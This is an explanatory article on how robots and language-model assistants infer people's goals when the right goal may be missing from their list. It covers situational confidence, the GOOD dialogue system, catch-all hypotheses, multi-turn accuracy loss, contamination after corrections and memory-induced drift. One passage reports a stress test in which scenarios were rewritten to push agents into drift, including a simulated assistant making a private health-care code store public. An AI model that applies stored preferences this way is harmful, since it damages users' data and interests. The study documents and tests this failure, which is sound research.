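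P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × θ·Φ(x))

where θ·Φ(x) is the cost of the movement: each feature value times its weight, added up. The robot applies Bayes' rule to every pair of θ and β. The researchers fix the length of θ at 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would give the same predictions, and β would then mean something different for each θ.

If one objective explains the movement well, it fits best with a high β, as though the person were pursuing it carefully. If no objective explains the movement, they all fit best with a β near zero, which treats the movement as random. Bobu and colleagues call β used this way the robot's situational confidence. At β = 0 all objectives make the same prediction, so the movement doesn't change their weights and the robot in effect ignores input it can't explain.

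The meal planner could do this with two values of β, its usual one and zero, each with a prior probability of one half. At β = 0 the person chooses at random and picks the low-salt dinner one time in three, which is more often than under either listed goal at the usual β. After ten low-salt dinners, the odds favour β = 0 by about 300 to 1, and the weight on the goal "cheap" is still 0.56. This result doesn't identify low salt as the person's goal, but it gives the planner a reason to look for a goal missing from its list.

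### Tests on a robot arm

In the demonstration study, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers used 19 values of θ, nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and a sample of 1,500 movements instead of every possible one.

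When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations pointed to the right objective with high confidence. With one good demonstration, the weight peaked at β = 100. With all 12 pooled, it peaked at about β = 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the weight spread almost evenly over all the objectives at the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations moved even more weight to the lowest β.

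The signal was less reliable when the missing feature overlapped with a known one. From a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a demonstration, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence.

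People's demonstrations could also make a known feature look unfamiliar to the robot. The robot's formula implied that the best way to keep the cup near the table was to lower it at once, but most people lowered it gradually. Several objectives were plausible after a single demonstration, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right one.

Joint inference is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it. For physical corrections, the researchers estimate β from the push itself. They calculate the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compare it with the real one:

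estimated β = k ÷ (2λ × (actual push² − gentlest push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on the person's effort. A push straight down gives a high β because it is an efficient way to lower a cup, while a push that turns the cup upright and only incidentally lowers it gives a low β. The robot uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to estimate how likely its features are to explain the new push, and it learns less from the push when that is unlikely.

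In recorded pushes from 12 more people, the estimated β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then used both the method that estimates β and one that learned from every push in full. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the method that estimates β kept it closer to the intended movement (p = 0.001), and the learned weights changed less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods.

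Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores an unexplained push avoids learning something wrong, but still doesn't learn that the cup should be upright.

### When a wrong list fits well enough

A list of hypotheses can lack the person's goal and still explain each input fairly well, so the robot mistakes the missing goal for slight noise. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation. The mistake is more likely with a rich list, because some hypothesis on it will fit almost any single input. The robot then needs many varied inputs to detect that no single hypothesis fits them all.

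Suppose the meal planner's user wants less salt, which is not one of the planner's two goals. The user picks the cheap dinner half the time, because lentil soup is both cheap and low in salt, and splits the other choices evenly. The cheap goal predicts these choices slightly better than random choice does. After 100 dinners the odds are about 26 to 1 in favour of the usual β, so the planner has no evidence that a goal is missing.

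A low β doesn't prove that a goal is missing. The method can't distinguish an incomplete list from a wrong model of how people choose, so a distracted person whose goal is on the list can also produce a low β. The experiments covered only one kind of task with a few features. Still, they show that a robot can detect some missing goals from behaviour alone, something it could never do using the weights on θ.

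Bobu and colleagues suggested that a robot with very low confidence could switch to a richer set of hypotheses instead of just learning less. Bobu later helped develop a system for conversational agents that adds hypotheses to its own list, although it does so throughout the conversation and doesn't estimate β.

### Lists that grow during a conversation

In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) present GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a system built for what they call open-universe assistance games. An assistance game models two players, a person who knows what they want and an assistant that has to infer it while helping. In the version Ma and colleagues start from, the person has one fixed goal from a known set. In an open-universe game, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and the reward is the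 number of active goals the assistant satisfies. For example, a shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then rule out dairy.

Exact inference is out of reach with an open list, so GOOD approximates it with language models, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that it converges on the right answer. Each candidate is a short list of goals, which they call a goal set. In the probabilistic version, a round works like this:

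1. **Propose.** A language model reads the current goal sets and the dialogue and writes a couple of new sets, which may include goals that the person has only implied.
2. **Compare.** The program samples 30 per cent of the possible pairs of goal sets. For each pair, a language model judges which set better represents what the person wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets a win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss point.
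3. **Score.** A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, turns the points into an estimate. With α = wins + 1 and β = losses + 1 (a different β from the rationality parameter), the mean is α ÷ (α + β).
4. **Sort.** GOOD treats a goal set as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance at most 0.02. It can ask the person about the others.
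5. **Remove.** A goal set drops out when its losses reach 5.

Three straight wins are enough for certainty, since they give a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. But the mean estimates how often a language model prefers one goal set to others, not the probability that the person wants it. The comparisons also aren't independent. If points carry over between rounds, as the pseudocode suggests, the model judges the same early remarks again in every round, and the variance shrinks even when the person has added nothing. Tempering is meant to correct this over-counting.

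GOOD's removal rule could discard strong goal sets in long conversations. Suppose the threshold of 5 applies to the running total of loss points, so that three lost comparisons remove a set. With ten sets on the list, each takes part in about 2.7 comparisons per round. A set that wins 90 per cent of its comparisons would still lose three in about 11 rounds, and GOOD would remove it while its mean was high enough to act on. A rule based on the share of comparisons lost would avoid this.

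### What the GOOD tests found

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. They compared it with two other assistants, one that read the whole conversation and one that read only a summary. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both on task performance, at a modestly higher cost per round. This comparison favors GOOD, because it had seven configurations and the other assistants had one each.

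A smaller evaluation with human raters gives clearer numbers. The raters scored shopping carts and, for four user profiles, the robot's actions.

| Method | Grocery carts, human rating | Robot actions, human rating | Robot actions, language-model rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, no goal list | 65% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, model picks the likeliest set | 77% | 62% | 48% |

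An explicit list of goals seems to help, especially with the robot. Human raters saw little difference between the two ways of ranking goals, but the language-model judge strongly favored pairwise comparisons on the robot tasks. The main results rely on language-model judges, so small differences between versions of GOOD deserve little trust.

An isolated test suggests that proposing the right goal is harder than recognising it. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the program picked from 20 candidates, four rewordings of each of five answers. Pairwise comparison chose a version of the right answer every time. Directly asking a model for the most likely candidate, or for a distribution over the candidates, succeeded 56 to 63 per cent of the time. When a language model wrote ten candidates itself, which might not include the right answer, pairwise comparison fell to 33 per cent. Answering directly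 without any candidates did about as well, at 37 per cent. The questions weren't about people's goals, so the figures may not carry over, but the test shows that a very good ranking method can't make up for a missing candidate.

### Whether a removed goal can return

Whether GOOD can restore a goal depends on what the language model is given when it proposes goals. In their main text, Ma and colleagues describe proposals based on the existing goal sets and the latest round of dialogue. Suppose a user mentions a doctor's advice about salt in round 2, but the low-salt set loses its comparisons during a discussion of a birthday cake and is dropped. In round 12 the user asks for an easy soup. Neither that request nor the surviving sets point to salt, so a model given only these could restore the low-salt goal only by luck.

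The prompt in the paper's appendix includes the whole conversation, so the model could pick up the doctor's advice again. But the prompt doesn't list the removed sets, and the lists must follow the person's "evolving wants and needs", which may tilt them towards recent remarks. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of mentioning salt in each round, low-salt would have a 64 per cent chance of returning within 20 rounds. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether a returning set keeps its old losses. If it does, the next check would remove the set again.

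The experiments don't settle the matter, because Ma and colleagues report no case in which GOOD removed a goal and later needed it. The simulated users also had fixed profiles and were told not to reveal their preferences quickly. The tests therefore measure how well GOOD discovers stable preferences, even though the framework allows for changing ones.

### The catch-all hypothesis

GOOD always keeps an entry called "Baseline", which stands for any goal that nobody has written down yet. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows how to fit one into Bayesian reasoning, using the example of a food inspector.

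An inspector has two hypotheses about a restaurant's kitchen, that it takes proper precautions or that it is careless. Each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection with salmonella if the kitchen is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it is careless. The inspector tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10 billion for a careful kitchen and about 1 in 3,000 for a careless one, so with equal priors the inspector should be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are improbable even for a careless kitchen. The inspector then thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive.

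Standard Bayesian updating can't add this hypothesis, because leaving it off the list gave it a prior of zero. Evidence that came before the hypothesis raises another puzzle, which the philosopher Clark Glymour identified in 1980. The inspector already knows the five results, so their probability is now one. Updating on them again changes nothing, so it is unclear how they could support the new hypothesis. LessWrong's page on the *problem of old evidence* describes the usual answer, which is to pretend that every hypothesis was there from the beginning.

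Wenmackers and Romeijn make that answer precise. The catch-all has a positive prior from the start, and a new hypothesis takes its prior out of the catch-all's share. The inspector then scores the new hypothesis on all the earlier evidence:

P(new | evidence) ÷ P(old | evidence) = [P(evidence | new) × P(new)] ÷ [P(evidence | old) × P(old)]

The probabilities of the old hypotheses stay in the same ratios to one another. With equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, without any further tests.

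They don't assign a number to the catch-all, because "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. All the other weights are then conditional on the right hypothesis being on the list. On this reading, the planner's 0.999 for cheap means "0.999 if the user wants either cheap or quick meals", which is a much weaker claim.

However, an assistant that must decide when to ask a question needs a number for the catch-all. A programmer could specify that the catch-all predicts random choices, which is equivalent to setting β = 0. With a prior of 0.05, it would overtake the "cheap" hypothesis after five low-salt dinners and have a weight of 0.94 after ten.

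### Scoring a goal thought of afterwards

Suppose that after the ten low-salt dinners someone adds "low-salt" to the planner's list with a prior of 0.10. If the planner kept an evidence log, it can score the new goal on all ten dinners, and the odds favor "low-salt" over "cheap" by about 12,000 to 1. If it kept only the current weights, it can't score the new goal on those dinners, so "low-salt" would start with odds of about 1 to 9 and need three more dinners to take a clear lead.

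Scoring new hypotheses on old evidence is risky when they were written to fit that evidence. The hypothesis "the user wants exactly these ten dinners in this order" gives the log a probability of one, while low-salt gives it only 0.006, so with equal priors the tailored hypothesis would be favored by 165 to 1. But ten choices from three types of dinner can produce 59,049 sequences, each with its own equally tailored hypothesis. If all these hypotheses equally share a prior the size of low-salt's, each gets 1/59,049 of it, and low-salt is favored by 357 to 1. A fair prior therefore has to reflect how many similar hypotheses someone could have written, which is hard to judge for free text.

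*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this is a problem in theory too. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list contains the truth ends up predicting as well as the true hypothesis. Wenmackers and Romeijn's method loses that guarantee, because a false hypothesis tailored to past data can always be added and become the most probable. The paper's alternative restores a version of the guarantee by giving a new hypothesis no advantage from old evidence, so only later observations can raise its standing. For the planner, this means waiting the three extra dinners.

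The sensible choice depends on where the hypothesis came from. If the user says "I'm trying to eat less salt", or a programmer adds the goal without looking at the log, the old dinners are a fair test and the planner should use them. If a language model wrote the hypothesis after reading the log, testing it on the same log counts the evidence twice, as in the simplified acceptance rule for prompted rejuvenation. In that case, three extra dinners are a short enough delay to accept, unless the user's health is at stake. Then the assistant should ask straight away.

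### What each remedy costs

A wide prior requires little extra evidence. Suppose "cheap" has half the prior, 500 other goals share the rest equally, and each low-salt dinner triples the odds of "low-salt" against "cheap". "Low-salt" then overtakes "cheap" after six such dinners. With 500,000 other goals, it takes only 12. Computing a likelihood for every listed goal after each dinner is a bigger burden. A very long list also makes a missing goal harder to notice, because some listed goal will nearly always fit the person's choices.

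A catch-all adds just one hypothesis to the calculation, but the planner can't use it to decide what to cook. Its value depends on the assistant asking a question when the catch-all's weight rises, and some of those questions will be unnecessary because the user was only being erratic. It also fails without warning when a wrong goal predicts the user's choices fairly well.

An assistant that generates hypotheses can come up with the missing goal, but this takes many model calls. With GOOD's settings, each round takes about 14 comparisons for a list of ten goal sets and 234 for a list of 40. The assistant also has to store the evidence log and guard against hypotheses tailored to that log.

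A planner could reduce this burden by using the weight on a catch-all to decide when to generate new goals. It would work with a short list until the catch-all gained weight, then ask the user or have a language model propose candidates. Wenmackers and Romeijn note that surprising evidence typically prompts the search for a new theory, although they leave the decision to search outside their model. GOOD has both a catch-all, called "Baseline", and a way to generate goals, but it proposes new goals every round, whether or not "Baseline" is winning its comparisons.

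## How language-model assistants settle on one reading too early

GOOD keeps its goals in a list, so a programmer can see which ones it has dropped. An ordinary chat assistant has no such list. It writes each reply directly from the conversation text, which doesn't record how probable each possible goal is. It can still settle on one reading of a request too early, but the mistake shows only in what it writes.

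### Collapse without explicit weights

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for a week of healthy dinners. "Healthy" could mean few calories or little salt. The assistant assumes few calories, doesn't mention the assumption, and plans seven small dinners, several of them with soy sauce or stock cubes. The user then says a doctor has told them to eat less salt. The assistant apologises and switches to reduced-salt soy sauce, but keeps the portions small even though the user never asked for fewer calories.

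This can happen because a language model predicts the next words from the conversation so far, including its own replies. Once the conversation contains a low-calorie plan, an edited low-calorie plan is a likely continuation. The assistant then behaves a little like a particle filter with one particle, which draws a single reading and builds on it. The comparison is loose because the model can still use the user's first message. Collapse in a chat assistant therefore means that the other readings no longer affect its replies, even though the words supporting them may still be in the conversation.

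An early guess can persist in the conversation, in a draft the assistant keeps editing, in a summary that replaces older messages, or in a memory that carries over to later conversations. Summaries and memories are riskier because they often keep the guess but drop the words that prompted it.

Researchers can't directly measure how much weight an assistant gives each possible reading of a request, so they compare its outputs. If the assistant does worse when the same facts arrive in pieces or in a different order, something other than the facts is affecting its answer.

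### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, made this comparison on a large scale by splitting each of 600 complete tasks into pieces. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the details one by one. A model that answers before it receives the detail about melting will give three hours, but the right answer is five.

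Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per message. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. The tasks covered Python code, database queries, tool calls, school mathematics, table captions and summaries of long documents. Fifteen models attempted them ten times in each of three forms: the original request, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, and the pieces spread over a conversation.

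With the bulleted list, the models kept 95 per cent of their original scores on average, but they kept only 61 per cent when the pieces came one at a time. The pieces therefore contained enough information, and spreading them across messages caused the drop. In a smaller test, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to lower scores. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version that their scoring favoured the split conversations, because it credited the best answer from any turn, while a single message allowed only one attempt.

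Most of the loss was in consistency. A model's good runs on a task, measured at the 90th percentile, were about 16 per cent worse in split conversations, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. An assistant that picks one reading and builds on it would show the same pattern, doing well when that reading is right and badly when it's wrong. Reducing the randomness of the models' word choice helped little. With that setting at zero for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points, compared with 3 for the original request. Today's models aren't fully deterministic even at zero, and a one-word difference early in a conversation can lead to larger differences later.

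Splitting a task did not hurt performance when later pieces left earlier work valid. Two models translated a ten-sentence document about as well when they got it two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once, because a model can translate most sentences separately.

### Early answers and what they leave behind

Models tended to score lower when they answered early. On the code and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4 when it first did so in each successive fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a premature answer contains assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements.

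These figures don't prove that answering early caused the failures. The researchers sorted the conversations by when the models happened to answer, and the tasks that drew early answers may have been harder. The stopping rule may also have widened the gap, because each conversation ended at the first correct answer. If the researchers measured timing against the number of turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always count as late.

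Another test in the same paper gives better evidence because it deliberately changes the conversation, adding a final message that repeats everything in the bulleted list. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the list alone, 59.1 in a split conversation, and 76.6 in a split conversation with the final reminder. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 84.4, 50.4 and 66.5. The reminder helped, so part of the problem was that the models had lost track of facts. But even with every fact in the latest message, scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than with the list alone. The main remaining difference was the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong answers.

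### Repeats on newer models

Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Philippe Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33 per cent, down from 39. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted 414 of the same tasks and tested eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the whole task came in one message and 55.4 per cent when it was split across a conversation. Here only the final answer counted, even if an earlier one was correct.

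Part of that gap may come from how the tasks were split. On database queries, five of the eight models, from the open Gemma 4 26B to Claude Sonnet 5, each solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly unless something in the split tasks was hindering them all. Gemma's accuracy rose from 42 to 64 per cent after training on split conversations, so this wasn't a hard limit.

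The same study also tested what happens when a user considers a change and decides against it. In one example, a user buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then says to keep the original number. The right answer doesn't change, yet accuracy was 8.1 points lower than in an ordinary split conversation. Two harmless clarifying questions in the same place lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so about half of the loss came from the extra talk. After four rejected proposals, the average loss for the four models in that test was 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 after the same amount of clarification.

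When a rejected proposal led a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer contained the rejected content about 60 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models often treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect.

The problem appeared milder in two other tests. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of conversations that use software tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. The conversation may not have caused even that drop, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier.

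### A mismatch between users and models

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that scores drop but blame the way users and models understand each other. They divide the assistant's job into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Liu and colleagues distinguish a model's ability to do a task once the task is clear from its ability to work out what the user wants, and argue that only the second breaks down. Users leave details out, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. In their view, an early, provisional answer is a reasonable response to training that rewards helpfulness. The problem arises when the user continues without objecting and the model takes this as approval.

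The proposed remedy is a second model, a mediator, which rewrites the whole conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. To teach the mediator a user's habits, a third model compares failed conversations with complete versions of the same tasks and writes rules. One such rule is that a user who hasn't explicitly approved the last solution isn't satisfied with it.

GPT-5.2 averaged about 91 per cent on four kinds of task when it received complete requests, 48.5 per cent when the requests were split across a conversation, and 72.6 per cent when the mediator was added to the split conversations. The mediator also raised the scores of GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek reasoning model in split conversations by 20 to 21 points. Better recall helped much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6 per cent in split conversations, 54.7 with a summary of the conversation, 56.5 with a memory system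 called Mem0 that retrieves stored facts, and 73.9 with the mediator.

The mediator's success doesn't settle the argument, because the mediator also removes the assistant's earlier answers. One set of its learned rules includes an instruction to ignore everything the AI said. If those answers caused the trouble, deleting them would help whether or not the mediator understood the user better. GPT-4o-mini reached 84.4 per cent on the same four kinds of task when given Laban's bulleted list, which also leaves out the assistant's replies. The two studies ran their conversations differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the benefit could come from starting afresh.

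Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap, because the missing details aren't in the conversation. This may be true of the first few messages, but by the end of a split conversation the user has supplied every detail. Liu and colleagues support their argument by citing a constant loss of about 60 per cent across models in Laban's results, but the models actually kept roughly 60 per cent of their scores.

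Training has since closed most of the gap in at least one area, school mathematics. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned first to hold back or ask for details while information was missing, and then to answer at the end of a split conversation as it would have answered the same task in a single message. The models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message scores. But the simulated user in these tests always supplies every detail eventually. When a real user never does, Liu and colleagues are right that the model can only guess or ask.

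### When the old reading survives a correction

In Laban's tests, the simulated user adds details but rarely tells the model that it has misunderstood. Lin and colleagues looked at what happens after an explicit correction in their study of early posterior collapse. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the review is an engineering post-mortem about a failed rollout. The assistant adds root causes, but the memo still plays down the failure, as a memo for a board might.

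The researchers use "contamination" to mean words, ideas or structure from an earlier reading of the request that remain in the final answer. Their main dataset had 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, each of which began with an ambiguous request that a later message resolved. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the answers. A model that overlooks contamination when writing an answer may also overlook it when grading one, and the study had no human graders to check this.

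Both models succeeded more often when the clarifying information came before the ambiguous request. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0 per cent of tasks in that order and 42.8 per cent in the reverse order. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro met about 74 per cent of the explicit constraints in both orders, but it satisfied the request as a whole less often when the ambiguous request came first. We would expect this if it patched an answer built for the wrong purpose.

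The researchers caution that they haven't fully separated this effect from recency bias and other effects of message position. A preference for the latest message should have helped when the clarification came last, but those conversations went worse. The models might instead give extra weight to whatever comes first, without ever committing to a reading of it.

In conversations that began with the ambiguous request, the models did worst on coding, succeeding on 24.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 37.5 per cent for planning and 69.3 per cent for writing. Contamination in coding averaged 0.256, about twice the 0.125 in writing. In a related test, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5 per cent of coding tasks but changed their work accordingly in only 86.4 per cent. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker coding results to the structure of code. A wrong guess about a program's data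 format affects every function that reads the data, whereas a writer can change the tone of a memo one sentence at a time.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, code was the newest models' strongest area in split conversations, which seems to contradict this. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 scored at least 85 per cent on code even after the user had accepted or rejected a change. But the only change users proposed in those tasks was renaming a function, which a model can fix in one place. It is still unknown whether the newest models can also undo a wrong data format.

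### Summaries, ledgers and lists of guesses

Long conversations can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so many assistants replace older messages with a summary. In a separate analysis, Lin and colleagues found that 62.5 per cent of summaries erased the ambiguity in the conversation. Only 5 per cent contained the wrong reading, so the usual fault was unjustified certainty. For the dinner request, a summary such as "the user wants healthy meals" would be accurate but would omit that nobody had yet asked what "healthy" meant.

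They also compared several ways for the model to track the conversation. In the table, a higher contamination score means more traces of the old reading. With the full conversation, the average score was 0.177 and only 1.2 per cent of answers scored 2 or more, so most answers probably had no traces.

| What the model used | Success | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 43.2% | 0.177 |
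| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Ledger with a single current state | 44.6% | 0.295 |
| List of several hypotheses | – | 1.029 |

The summary improved success, probably because it was easier to work from, but it also increased contamination. The ledger, an explicit record of the task's current state, increased contamination even more. A record with room for only one reading forces the model to choose before the user has resolved the ambiguity, and the choice then looks like a settled fact.

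The result for the list of hypotheses is surprising because keeping several guesses is the standard protection against collapse. Lin and colleagues explain that their prompt made the model list guesses but gave it no procedure for removing those the user had ruled out. Their measure of contamination may also account for part of the score, because an answer that discusses several readings will contain traces of the wrong one. Listing more hypotheses also had an inconsistent effect on success. As the number rose from one to five, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 4.7 to 19.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 22.6 to 5.0 per cent. HyperTrace avoids this weakness by scoring its hypotheses outside the conversation.

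Laban and colleagues recommend that when a conversation has gone wrong, the user ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then paste the result into a new chat. This leaves the model's earlier answers out of the new chat. But the model may present one of its own guesses as a requirement when it writes the consolidated version, so the user should check that version before pasting it.

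### Rebuilding the answer after a correction

If old drafts cause the trouble, telling the model to discard them should help. In a small test, Lin and colleagues gave the model a clarification, either alone or with an instruction to drop its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success was higher with this instruction, which they call rollback, at 27.5 per cent compared with 17.5, and contamination was zero compared with 0.100. The percentages fit 40 trials in each condition, which would mean 11 successes with rollback and 7 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, and even with rollback nearly three quarters of the attempts failed.

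A second test compared four ways to handle an ambiguous request. In the two-phase version, the assistant first resolves the ambiguity, then answers the clarified request.

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two-phase | 0% | 0.00 |

This test was even smaller: its figures are consistent with groups of only 10 or 11 conversations. Lin and colleagues present both tests as checks on the mechanism, not as a general solution. The contamination scores are much higher than in the main tests, so they are useful only for comparing the four policies with one another.

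The assistants that asked first never committed to a wrong reading, yet some of their answers still contained traces of one, so early commitment can't be the only cause of contamination. Chen and colleagues found similar evidence when they put the original request, the proposed change and its rejection into a single message. The model had no earlier answer to hold on to, but accuracy still fell by 7.5 points. A model can be misled by an idea simply because it appears in the text, and asking more questions won't prevent that.

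### Stored preferences in the wrong place

Starting a new chat gets rid of old drafts, but many assistants also save notes about the user and add them to later conversations. Even an accurate note can do harm when the assistant applies it to an unrelated task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the assistant later has to merge a large product catalogue for work, it chooses a "quick" check of the data, although the job needs a comprehensive one.

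To measure the problem, researchers wrote 105 work scenarios in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario included settings for which a wrong value would do damage. The assistant handled it with no memories, with neutral memories, or with memories of a personal trait such as impatience or thrift. The researchers counted how many of these settings received a worse value than the model chose without memories. Neutral memories worsened 5 to 12 per cent of them, depending on the model. Memories of a trait worsened 38 to 83 per cent across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

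These are worst-case figures, because a program rewrote each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 drift as far as possible. The memories also sometimes shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove shared words, the effect fell to 85 per cent of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. Shared vocabulary therefore explains more than half of the effect for GPT-5.4.

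Real tools have similar settings. An automated scan of 6,062 tools in a public registry flagged 10 per cent as vulnerable. The researchers then tried to cause drift in simulated copies of 100 tools, and succeeded with 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. If those rates hold across the registry, about one tool in seven is vulnerable to a determined attempt. In one simulated case, the assistant made a store of regulated health-care code public instead of private.

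Drift also occurred with three widely used memory systems that automatically choose what to save. Dabas and colleagues found that these systems often removed the context of a preference and stored it as a general instruction. The meal planner's five cheap dinners, for example, might become "the user always wants the cheapest option". A different assistant could then read that note while choosing a backup service for the user's business, with no indication that the preference was about dinner. According to the paper, neither warnings in the prompt nor filters that select relevant memories fully solve the problem.

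### Forgetting a preference or clinging to a wrong one

Other assistants fail to use a preference when they should. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test with 100 invented users and 1,300 preferences. Each user reveals preferences over a long history of conversations, then makes a request to which one of those preferences applies. The histories range from about 2,000 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word) to 247,000.

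Models followed preferences less well as the history grew. With the total held at 142,000 tokens, scores also fell when more of the unrelated conversation came between the user's preference and the final question. Models also did worse when users only hinted at a preference, for example by describing a bad experience, than when they stated it outright. In both cases the decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, probably because most of the other models made little use of preferences to begin with.

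A one-sentence reminder to consider the user's past preferences helped the two GPT-5 models about as much as retrieving the relevant messages did, except in the longest histories, where retrieval worked better. The similar gains in shorter histories suggest that the models could still find the preference but didn't search for it without a reminder. The users were synthetic, a language model graded the open-ended answers, and each test ran only once, so the general trends are more reliable than small differences between models.

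A user may not be able to tell whether an assistant has forgotten a request or is still following an earlier interpretation. For example, a user who asked for less salt might get a salty dinner. If the assistant has forgotten the request, repeating it should be enough. If it is still working from its earlier low-calorie plan, it may restate the request perfectly and keep editing the wrong plan. The user can check by putting the complete request, in their own words, into a new chat with no saved memories. If the new plan is right, the assistant can do the task, and something in the old conversation or memory interfered. If a reminder in the old chat then fixes the plan, the assistant had probably lost track of the request. If it doesn't, the old plan is more likely the cause.

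Telling an assistant to review all of the user's past preferences improves its results on RealPref, but it could encourage the assistant to apply a taste for cheap dinners to a business decision. Neither study ran the other's test, so they don't show how large this trade-off is. A saved note would be safer if it recorded where the preference came from and whether the user had confirmed it. "Less salt at dinner, on a doctor's advice" is harder to misapply than "prefers bland food", and the user can correct it if the advice changes.

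## Why an assistant that feels certain stops asking

Asking the user a question can correct nearly all of the errors described so far. A user who says "less salt, please" tells the meal planner in one sentence what it might not learn from weeks of dinners. But questions take the user's time, so an assistant has to decide when one is worth asking, and it bases that decision on the same weights that may be wrong.

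### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the weight of the leading hypothesis. If the assistant acts on that hypothesis without asking, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. Assuming that the user's answer always reveals the right goal, the assistant should ask if

(1 − p) × loss from acting on the wrong goal > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong dinner lowers the user's utility by 10 units and a question lowers it by 1. At p = 0.7, a question prevents an average loss of 3 units, so the planner asks. At p = 0.95, it prevents an average loss of only half a unit, so the planner goes ahead without asking.

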